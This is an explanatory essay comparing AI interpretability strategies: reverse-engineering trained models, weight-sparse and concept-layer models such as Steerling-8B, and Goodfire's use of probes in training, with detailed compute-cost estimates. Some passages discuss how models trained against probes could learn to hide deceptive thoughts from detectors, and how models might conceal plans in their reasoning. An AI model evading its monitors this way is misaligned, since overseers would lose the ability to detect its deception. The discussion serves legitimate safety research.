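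The AI Frontiers commentary favors representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. Its author has worked on the method and credits it with making models more honest and harder to jailbreak, but does not compare it with simple baselines, as Smith and colleagues did for SAEs. In practice, the method is close to the probes and steering that Nanda recommends. The commentary and Nanda differ more on resources. The commentary calls for less money and talent to go to mechanistic interpretability and advises planners to assume that it will fail, while Nanda wants ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several.

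### Replies from people who want deeper understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, replied to the pragmatic view. He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, while a debugger can reveal that several of her assumptions were wrong. He also argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

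Nanda's own forecast supports the second point. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he guessed that reading models' written reasoning would remain valuable for another one to three years, but not indefinitely. Models might start reasoning in lists of numbers, use shorthand that people can't follow, or learn to hide their plans. Similarly, a commenter on Gao's post warned that using probes to correct a model gives it an incentive to hide what the probes detect.

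Gao also thinks ambitious work has good ways to measure progress. Researchers can test a circuit's faithfulness, or replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanation and see how much performance drops. But he says that on the strictest measures he and others can devise, every existing technique scores exactly zero. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they also support Nanda's view that full understanding is a long way off.

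Another commenter asked what Gao's goal would mean in practice. To answer any question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it, which the commenter considered impossible. If good approximations are enough, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. Even so, the commenter wanted this research to continue because it might produce new tools and might be more likely to work on future models.

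Other critics objected to judging research by its expected usefulness. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would change the world. Nanda's colleague Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives the example of Galileo, who had impressed Venice's senators by spotting distant ships with a telescope. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

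After a reader objected that Galileo was not just idly curious, Bau revised the story to explain that Galileo was already interested in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The revised story is closer to Nanda's advice to explore where important answers are likely to be. It is also a single famous success, so it is weak evidence of how often curiosity-driven research pays off.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more practical objection that studying a model's internals takes extra work, yet Nanda's rules compare the results with those of methods that don't require it. The projects that survive may be the ones that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a real risk, but researchers also came to overrate SAEs by ignoring simple alternatives.

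*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to interpret models. In one version, the first part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. The second part receives only that list and must predict the model's behaviour or answer a person's questions about it. Developers could improve the assistant with more data and compute, so this approach might suit large models better than months of human work. But people would then have to check whether the assistant's explanations were faithful.

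### Where the freed effort would go

Nanda would move some researchers from reverse-engineering to probes, steering and careful study of behaviour, and AI Frontiers would move effort to representation engineering and other safety work. Neither proposes moving researchers to interpretable-by-design models. Gao would keep people working on deep understanding, including in the mixed class. The end-to-end proposal would shift effort from people tracing circuits to compute for training assistants.

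The ratio between the two routes can therefore be misleading. McAleese's figures put 118 people in reverse-engineering and related work. If 30 of them moved to purely behavioural tests, the ratio would fall from about 30:1 to 22:1, even though nobody had started building interpretable models. If the same 30 moved from SAEs to probes instead, the ratio would not change, because both count as reverse-engineering under the rule used earlier.

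The negative results on SAEs give some support to Guide Labs' argument that developers should build concepts into a model instead of trying to recover them afterwards. But the linear probe also avoided the problem, without a new architecture or training run. If a customer only needs to detect harmful requests, an interpretable model has to offer something better than a probe that is already nearly perfect on the available test. The model is more likely to justify its cost when a customer needs to see which concepts produced a decision, since a probe can't show that.

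## The case for combining the routes

The choice between reverse-engineering and interpretable design matters less if work on one makes the other easier. OpenAI researchers train small interpretable models partly to learn how ordinary ones work, and Goodfire uses tools made for interpreting trained models to steer the training of new ones. Both projects count as mixed under the rule used earlier.

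### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent superposition rather than untangle it afterwards. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so the network can spread one concept across many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Limiting each neuron to a few connections leaves the network much less room to do this.

They trained language models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and kept fewer weights as training went on, usually reaching the final number about halfway through. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zeroed weight could return because training still updated every weight, and a large enough update put it back among the largest.

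To find out whether these models were easier to read, they wrote 20 small Python tasks. In each one the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing one bracket or two. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They gave every node an on-off switch, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An automatic search set the switches to minimise

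task loss + *c* × number of nodes left on

where *c* determines how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value over the training data. The finished circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of roughly 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than circuits in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well, measured by the number of edges (the nonzero weights that connect a circuit's nodes). Removing only a circuit's nodes made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The sparse model took far more compute than the dense one.

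The circuits are also much more detailed than older ones. The GPT-2 small circuit for the Mary and John sentences consists of 26 whole attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is awkward, because his team built a new model while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

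### Closing a quotation mark

The clearest example is the circuit for ending a piece of quoted text in Python, which must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. In an early layer, two neurons read the opening mark. One responds to either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a quotation. The other gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
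2. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, however much text has come since. It copies the second neuron's number from there to the end of the text.
3. A positive number makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative one makes it close with a single mark.

The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and these are enough to do the task almost perfectly. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not part of this circuit. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

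A second circuit gives better evidence that the researchers understood what they had found. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues realised that averaging could cause errors: two open brackets among 40 words and symbols give the same average as one among 20, so the model should treat a long nested list as a simple one. They tested this on the whole model, and it did fail on long lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list.

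Researchers found a weakness on long lists by reading sparse models, then saw dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. This is the best reason in the paper to think researchers can learn something about dense models by studying sparse ones.

These examples are favourable, though, because the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple. They interpreted the circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and also simplified the bracket circuit manually. Its main channels have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out add another 1,217. Researchers therefore still have to reverse-engineer a sparse model, and others have since challenged how faithful the resulting circuits are.

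Gao also says that neurons picked at random are generally much less readable than the ones in these circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of selected circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which is fair, but when 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, any total for the whole model looks impressive. The fraction of nonzero weights that can be explained is therefore the more useful result.

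### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion with its other units. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so the chip can either process blocks that are almost all zeros or use the slower units.

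Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods that leave fewer neurons permanently inactive would help, but wouldn't close the gap with dense models. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring that can carry any weight to any place, so it could never pack in as much computation as a chip designed for dense ones. They therefore expect sparse models to stay behind the frontier.

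A second difficulty, which cheaper compute wouldn't solve, is keeping sparse models interpretable as they grow. "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" reports no success in doing this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The trend below that size is more encouraging. Making a model of fixed size sparser reduces its capability, but widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its capability and its interpretability.

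### Bridges to an ordinary model

Since nobody is likely to use a sparse model as a product, its value for safety depends mostly on what researchers can learn from it about dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two directly with bridges, the learned translations mentioned earlier. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one. At each stage of the computation, one half of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates in the opposite direction.

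Even when the translation is accurate, the sparse model could still compute its answers in a different way, so training also includes mixed runs. In these, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers, or the other way round. The mixed run is trained to end with the same prediction as the dense model alone, which pushes the sparse model to do similar work at the same stage.

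They tested the bridges in two experiments, both with four-layer models. In the first, they gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark. They found the sparse model's channel for the type of mark, set it to the value for a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark.

The second experiment used two lines of Python, "while True", which needs a colon after it, and "return True", which needs a new line. Gao and colleagues gave the models the "return" line and changed a sparse channel to the value it would have had for "while". The dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

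The bridges therefore carried some meaning from one model to the other, but two hand-picked channels in tiny models are weak evidence for broader claims. Steering the dense model's output also doesn't prove that the dense model computes the answer the way the sparse model does. And a bridge is worth the effort only if researchers can learn something from it that they would miss with the easier comparison of two prompts described earlier, such as how the model uses the information afterwards.

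A bridge also shares a weakness with other tools for dense models. It is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so anything it fails to translate is missing from the explanation.

### From small transparent models to large ones

Gao and colleagues propose two ways forward. The first is to build a series of transparent models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They hope that sparse and dense models of all sizes use some of the same basic circuits. If so, researchers could catalogue these circuits in the transparent models and know what to look for in a frontier model. In the forum post announcing the work, they call a fully interpretable model of moderate size their main route to impact and suggest it could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. Gao's own plan starts with an interpretable equivalent of the less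 capable GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to build the next model.

The evidence for shared circuits is thin so far. Besides the mistake they share on long lists, sparse and dense models tend to do poorly at predicting the same words and symbols, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can have the same weaknesses without using the same circuits. Sparse models also take much more compute to train. At the present penalty, a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense model, not counting the work of interpreting it. Gao and colleagues expect that automated tools may have to do much of that work, and they accept that larger models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

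The second proposal is to explain less of the model. A developer could train a bridged sparse model only on text where a frontier model might deceive people, refuse requests or pursue goals of its own. This could take much less compute, and it addresses the behaviour that safety researchers care about most. I find it the more promising of the two proposals for safety, but the developer must already have examples of the behaviour, and the most worrying deception is the kind nobody has noticed. The sparse model must also be capable enough to reproduce the relevant computation, and sophisticated deception may draw on much of the frontier model's knowledge.

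This work uses few people and a lot of compute. The OpenAI paper has six authors, so moving ten reverse-engineering researchers to similar projects would more than double a team that size. Without a much larger compute budget, though, they would mostly study models that can complete short pieces of Python.

### Using interpretability tools during training

Goodfire combines the routes by keeping the ordinary architecture and changing how the model learns, an approach it calls intentional design. McGrath's essay for Goodfire, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, describes the aim as controlling what a model learns from each training example. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* presents this as a complement to reverse-engineering finished models.

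McGrath's example is a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Each text produces a gradient, the set of small changes to the weights that would make the model predict that text better. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate which features those changes would strengthen. Some of these features relate to maths, others to pirate speech, and a few to accidental habits such as starting sentences with "So". A developer could then train the model to learn the maths without the pirate speech.

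McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate part of each update, fails because the training data still reward pirate speech, so the model finds another way to represent it. His principle is "not to fight against gradient descent". He says some algorithms can select what the model learns without causing this problem, though he doesn't explain in the essay how they work. Goodfire's current methods can shape only fairly simple behaviour. Its long-term aim is to let people give feedback in ordinary language that changes the right parts of the model.

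### What Goodfire has achieved so far

Goodfire's first published demonstration is more modest than the pirate example. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Checking a factual claim normally requires a person or another model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for every training example. The researchers instead collected one set of verdicts by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims from Gemma's answers with web search, then trained probes to predict those verdicts from Gemma's activations.

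One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model is prompted to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes grade the withdrawals and corrections, and their scores become part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500, according to Goodfire's blog post on the work, *Features as Rewards*. The same money would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

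On 999 prompts kept out of training, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. About 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which stopped it from building on its earlier mistakes. The remaining 13 or so came from the corrections fixing individual claims. The best results also required the model to try each correction 32 times, with the probes used to select the best attempt.

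Without the new training, Gemma already achieved a reduction of about 31% when the researchers monitored it and inserted corrections in the same way. The system is useful, but much of its benefit comes from running probes while the model is in use. It also doesn't test the selective learning in McGrath's pirate example, because the probes only supply a score.

Another team had less success with a similar idea. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder to score a robot's possible actions. The features were related to the task, and choosing actions by their scores raised the scores a great deal, but the robot didn't succeed more often. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful when people optimise for it.

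### Whether models learn to defeat the tools

Safety researchers worry less about a failed robot task than about the objection in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, which resembles Amodei's worry about the hidden exam. If a developer penalises bad thoughts detected in a model's activations, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector can't see. People on AI safety forums call such training "the most forbidden technique".

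Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the technique have this problem. Its main answer is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The frozen copy processes the new model's text, and the probes are run on the frozen copy's activations. Since the probes are never run on the new model's own activations during training, the new model can't improve its score by rearranging them and has to write different text instead.

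This removes the most direct way to cheat, but the new model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy represents as true. Goodfire's better evidence is that the reward probes worked as well as before when Prasad and colleagues ran them on the new model's own activations after training. In this setting, changing the model's behaviour seems to have been easier than changing how it represents facts.

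McGrath's second answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools fast enough to run on every example, such as sparse autoencoders. Before release, a developer could test the model with slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate it at length. He says this is still hypothetical. He also points out that the most successful tools so far are based on similar assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several.

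*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a team lead at Google DeepMind, supports doing the research, though not yet using it. The post argues that some goals are easier to specify with a model's internals than with its behaviour, such as that the model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. It also points out that training on behaviour is imperfect, yet everyone does it. The author is most worried about developers who keep retraining the probe as the model changes, since this would eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If they kept the probe frozen, they could probably train a fresh one afterwards.

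Critics replied that training on internals removes the last independent check. A developer that trains only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If it trains on the activations and the bad signs disappear, it has nothing more basic to check. The author answered that "internals" covers many methods, and that an elaborate tool may still work after a simple probe has failed. One critic doubted that reinforcement learning is safer than sending the gradient directly through the probe, guessing that the direct method might defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to evade many.

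Goodfire's result is evidence against that guess, but only for hallucinations. A model that makes up a date can easily raise its reward by admitting that it isn't sure. A model that deceives people to achieve a goal would have to give up that goal to become honest, so hiding the deception might be easier than stopping. The case for using these tools to train away hallucinations is already fairly good. I would not use them to train against deception until someone has planted a deceptive goal in a model, trained against it, and used a separate tool to check whether the goal is still there.

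## What a research result costs on each route

A researcher who reverse-engineers a language model starts with one that someone else has paid to train. A researcher with an idea for a more interpretable model usually has to train one to test the idea. That makes reverse-engineering much cheaper to start, although training a full set of sparse autoencoders can take as much compute as training an interpretable model.

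### Starting from a finished model

Anyone can download an open-weight model from Google, Meta or Alibaba for free. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single high-end gaming card. The software is also free. Researchers use a library called TransformerLens to read and change a model's activations, and another called SAELens to train sparse autoencoders or load existing ones. They can also browse features on Neuronpedia without writing code.

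A student can train a small sparse autoencoder alone. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained some on activations from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using about 50 million tokens (words or word fragments). With 16,384 features, this takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A modern graphics processor (GPU) running at a good speed could do that in 12 minutes, though ordinary research code might need an hour or two.

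A researcher who reverse-engineers a network can often skip the training by using models and autoencoders that others have released. *HalluSAE* (2026) looked for signs of hallucination in Gemma 2 9B using Google's public autoencoders, each with 131,072 features, and all of the work ran on eight gaming graphics cards. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) checked the labels that people attach to features, at every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The team deliberately used public models, autoencoders and labels because most researchers work with those.

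Free tools also influence which models people study. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) was meant to include transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. It reports no known public transcoders for three of its models, including Llama 3.1 8B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) had transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and released more under a free licence. A student with three months for a project will naturally choose a model that already has transcoders.

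### Pricing one training run

The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, which makes six. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens:

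6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations

An Nvidia H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, would take 45,000 hours to complete the run. Rental prices vary by supplier and contract length. At an assumed $2 to $3 an hour, the run would cost $90,000 to $135,000.

The real run took longer. Madsen and colleagues report that it used 320 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for about 21 days, or about 161,000 GPU-hours, to process the first 1.2 trillion tokens. The remaining 150 billion would add about 20,000 GPU-hours at the same speed. If an A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, the full run would cost $180,000 to $360,000.

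This is a lot for a university group but only 2–4% of the $9.3 million in funding that Guide Labs had announced. The salaries of the paper's nine authors very probably cost more.

### Labels and trial runs

Guide Labs also had to label its training text with concepts. The final labelling took relatively little compute because the model that did it had only 0.6 billion parameters and only had to read the text, not learn from it. Reading takes about two operations per parameter per token, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, equal to 3% of the compute for training Steerling-8B.

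A much larger model tagged the 44 million sample passages, but even at 1,000 tokens per passage, including instructions and answers, the tagging would add only about another 3%.

The labels took more work than these figures show. Madsen and colleagues tried several models for the tagging. Some got stuck repeating the same text, and one often produced answers that the researchers' software couldn't read. An error rate of 1% would have spoiled nearly half a million passages. When they grouped the tags into concepts, they had to discard about 17,000 of the 80,000 groups as incoherent. They also asked nine people to name a sample of 100 concepts from lists of associated words, which produced 303 answers. At that rate, covering all 33,732 labels would take about 100,000. Designs that don't use named concepts, such as weight-sparse models, avoid this work.

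Trial runs are the other source of extra compute. Madsen and colleagues tested seven design choices on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training each version on 20 to 30 billion tokens. Including one shared baseline, the eight runs together used 2–3% as much compute as training the final model. They also trained dozens of small models to measure how performance changes with size, which may have added as much as 11%. At least six later tests on the full-size model, at 10 billion tokens each, added about 4%.

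The labelling and reported experiments therefore added at most about a quarter to the compute bill. But companies seldom report every failed run. If the unreported runs used as much compute as the final model, the whole project would have cost roughly $400,000 to $800,000 at the A100 prices assumed above.

### What the small tests missed

Guide Labs kept its trial runs small to limit their cost, and some of them led to wrong conclusions. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden words, so Guide Labs had to decide how many to hide. In the small test, hiding more words as training went on seemed very slightly better than hiding a random share throughout, so it chose that schedule.

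In the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint, when the schedule began to hide more than half of the words. By the end, it had fallen by about a quarter from that peak. The small test run could hardly have revealed this drop, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters scores close to chance on MMLU after so little training. Madsen and colleagues had used a finer measure of MMLU performance, but it was too noisy to distinguish between the two schedules.

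The labelled and unlabelled concepts also began to carry overlapping information late in the run, which had not happened in the small models. A third fault was unrelated to size. When the researchers tried to strengthen individual concepts in the finished model, about a third of the less common ones never activated, because training had never included that kind of edit.

Guide Labs used the last 150 billion tokens of training to repair most of the damage. Testing all seven design choices at full size beforehand would have taken about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or nearly five months on the same 320 chips. No start-up the size of Guide Labs would run those tests, and neither would most large companies.

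Small models did forecast some things well. Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve to models that each used less than a two-hundredth of Steerling-8B's compute, and it predicted that Steerling-8B would have an average error of 2.61 at filling in words. The actual error was 2.72, while a simpler straight-line forecast gave 2.25. Researchers can therefore use small models to estimate a large model's average performance, but they may still miss a problem with a particular ability.

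Small tests can be misleading in reverse-engineering too, since a circuit found in GPT-2 small may not exist in a larger model. But researchers can check a finding on a larger open-weight model by rerunning the analysis, whereas they have to train another model to check a new architecture at a larger scale.

### A full set of sparse autoencoders is expensive too

Circuit tracing across a whole model needs dictionaries for every layer, and making them can take as much compute as training a model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes one such set that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 2 models. It contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 if each level of sparsity counts separately. The team trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

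The autoencoders took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule above gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and at least 6.3 × 10²² for the autoencoders. That minimum is almost exactly the figure for Steerling-8B. Google DeepMind (2024) also reported that the autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, which was trained on 8 trillion tokens. This gives 6.5 × 10²² operations.

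Storage was also a problem. The activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, roughly 200 times as much. Lieberum and colleagues still found it cheaper to keep the activations on disk than to regenerate them for each autoencoder.

For the successor, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first set, and trained more than a trillion parameters. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), it covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models and includes tools that span several layers at once, which need more compute and memory. It probably took much more total compute than the first set. Similar tools are also available from outside Google, such as Qwen-Scope, which was released in May 2026 for Alibaba's Qwen models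 and is listed in the references of *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

The table compares the main examples using the H100 speed and prices assumed earlier. Real costs would be higher, as they were for Steerling-8B.

| Work | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Cost at $2–3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 | Under $1 |
| An average sparse autoencoder in Gemma Scope | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 22 | $44–66 |
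| One trial of a design with 1.5 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 125 | $250–375 |
| One trial that trains a finished 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 333 | $670–1,000 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 6.3 × 10²² | 44,000 | $88,000–131,000 |
| Training Steerling-8B | 6.5 × 10²² | 45,000 | $90,000–135,000 |

Reverse-engineering isn't cheap in total, but it divides into small pieces. A researcher with an idea for a better sparse autoencoder can try it on one layer of an existing model for the price of a meal and compare the result with Google's. They can't test a new architecture this way, because they first have to train a model that uses it.

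Sharing also helps reverse-engineering more at present. Lieberum and colleagues released their dictionaries partly because the cost of a full set was limiting research outside companies. Google paid once, and hundreds of people can now use the same dictionaries to study different questions. Interpretable models can be shared in the same way. Neuronpedia hosts the weight-sparse model by Gao and colleagues, and Guide Labs published Steerling-8B's base weights and supporting code (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). A student can study either model for free but has to pay for training to change its design.

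### Who can afford which work

A doctoral student with one H100 would need just over five years, about the length of a doctorate, to train a model like Steerling-8B. With eight H100s, she would need nearly eight months to get one result, which might be negative. In that time, a student who studies existing models could drop several bad ideas and still write a paper or two. Neel Nanda's rule of giving a curiosity-led project about two weeks would be hard to follow in a field where one training run takes three weeks.

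This matters for careers because universities and fellowship programmes judge young researchers largely by what they publish. A supervisor who cares about her students' prospects has good reason to steer them towards studying existing models, whatever she thinks of building interpretable ones.

Small interpretable models are affordable, though. Rudin's group can find a good decision tree in seconds, and most university groups could afford to build a concept bottleneck model for x-rays. Cost therefore pushes academics who favour interpretable design towards tabular data and images, which is probably one reason there is so little evidence on readable language models.

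A small language model can take little compute to train, but the amount depends heavily on its design. Training Pythia-70m, which Open Philanthropy set as the minimum for its applicants, on about 300 billion tokens takes around 88 hours on an H100. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for the same capability, so matching Pythia-70m with one would take 8,800 to 88,000 hours.

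Cost can't explain the choices of the richest organisations. Anthropic and Goodfire employ more than half of the interpretability researchers McAleese counted, and either could easily pay for several runs like Guide Labs'. If they mostly study ordinary models, it is because they expect to learn more that way or because they and their customers use those models.

### Making new designs cheaper to test

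Public supercomputers could help, depending on how their operators divide the time. A grant of 10,000 H100-hours would cover 80 trials with 1.5 billion parameters but less than a quarter of one full run. Many small grants would produce many small models and would not show whether the designs work at a useful size. It might be better to follow the example of Google's Gemma Scope and have one well-funded group train interpretable models in several sizes and publish them with their labels and training data.

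Publishing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, would also save money. Guide Labs saved one every 50 billion tokens. If it released them all, an outside group could start from the midpoint of the run, before the MMLU score fell, and try a gentler schedule. Guide Labs has itself benefited from this kind of openness, borrowing its approach to the last stage of training from OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its instruction data from OLMo 3.

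Adapting an existing model instead of training a new one would save the most. Researchers have already converted ordinary language models into B-cos networks by fine-tuning, and one of Guide Labs' repairs to its Steerling-8B model suggests that some useful properties can be added late in training. To make the model respond better when users turn a concept up, Madsen and colleagues trained it on four passes through a set of 400 million tokens, about 0.1% of its total training. In a test of this repair, the quality of the steered text rose from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the model's other abilities hardly changed.

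That model had a concept layer from the start, so the repair doesn't show that one can be added to an ordinary model afterwards. Guide Labs would probably expect such a conversion to work badly, given its view of ordinary training. Someone could test this by inserting a concept layer into an open model with 8 billion parameters and training it on 10 billion labelled tokens, which would cost around $1,000 in compute. If the converted model did as well as Steerling-8B on Guide Labs' measures, researchers could test new concept layers without paying for pretraining each time.

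## How much capability an interpretable design gives up

An interpretable model can be less capable than an ordinary one even if it costs no more to train. The largest test of this loss in capability is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. Guide Labs also trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer, and comparing them is the fairest way to measure how much the layer reduces capability.

### How Steerling-8B splits a score

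Most of Steerling-8B is a 32-layer transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chatbots. After the last layer, its state at each position in the text is a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. An ordinary model multiplies these by a list of weights for each word in its vocabulary and adds up the results to get that word's score. Steerling-8B does the same, but first splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

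The known concepts are the 33,732 that Guide Labs labelled in the training text. The discovered concepts are 101,196 more that the model developed during training. Each concept has its own direction, another list of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks estimate from *h* how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1, and the model multiplies the concept's direction by that strength. The residual is what the concepts don't account for.

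A word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, so it splits in the same way, with no approximation:

score = known concepts · *W* + discovered concepts · *W* + residual · *W*

Here *W* is the word's list of weights. As a small example, suppose *h* has only two numbers, (2.4, 0.5), and the weights for "olive" are (2, 1). The score is 2.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.3. The model detects "Mediterranean cuisine", with direction (2, 1), at strength 0.8, and an unnamed discovered concept, with direction (1, −1), at strength 0.5:

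| Part | Its share of *h* | Contribution to the score for "olive" |
|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean cuisine | (1.6, 0.8) | 4.0 |
| Discovered concept | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| Residual | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | (2.4, 0.5) | 5.3 |

If a user switches off only the cuisine concept, the score falls by exactly 4.0. The two concepts supply 85% of the score. Madsen and colleagues report an average of about 88% for Steerling-8B, but that includes discovered concepts as well as labelled ones. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts at a time, so users don't have to read through all 135,000 concepts.

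The three parts always add up to the original *h*, so the output layer receives the same information as in an ordinary model, except during some training steps that blank out the residual.

Guide Labs also changed how the model generates text. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token after another. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one by one, beginning where its predictions are most confident. The designers wanted the model to learn to handle blanks, and they wanted a concept to be able to influence a whole phrase.

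### Models with and without the concept layer

For the scaling study, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. All four families used the same text and training settings. For each family, they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each budget to find the one with the lowest loss (the average error at predicting words).

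They describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, which is a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², or 250 times the largest budget. (That is more than the 6.5 × 10²² in the previous section because it includes the attention calculations and the concept layer.)

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of interpretability:

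- how accurately the model detects the labelled concepts;
- how little the known and discovered concepts overlap;
- how much of each score comes from concepts, not the residual;
- how well the words that a concept favours match its label, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5.

All four improved with compute in both the autoregressive and the diffusion models. Forecasts from the small models were also fairly accurate for Steerling-8B. The predicted share of the score that comes from concepts was 92%, compared with an actual 88%, and the predicted label rating was 3.87, compared with an actual 3.77.

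The result for overlap, where lower is better, is less clear because two forecasts disagree. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone. But it is much worse than the 0.62 given by a second forecast, which treated model size and amount of text separately and fitted the small models more closely. Training Steerling-8B to follow instructions then raised the overlap to 2.86.

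### What the "fixed offset" means

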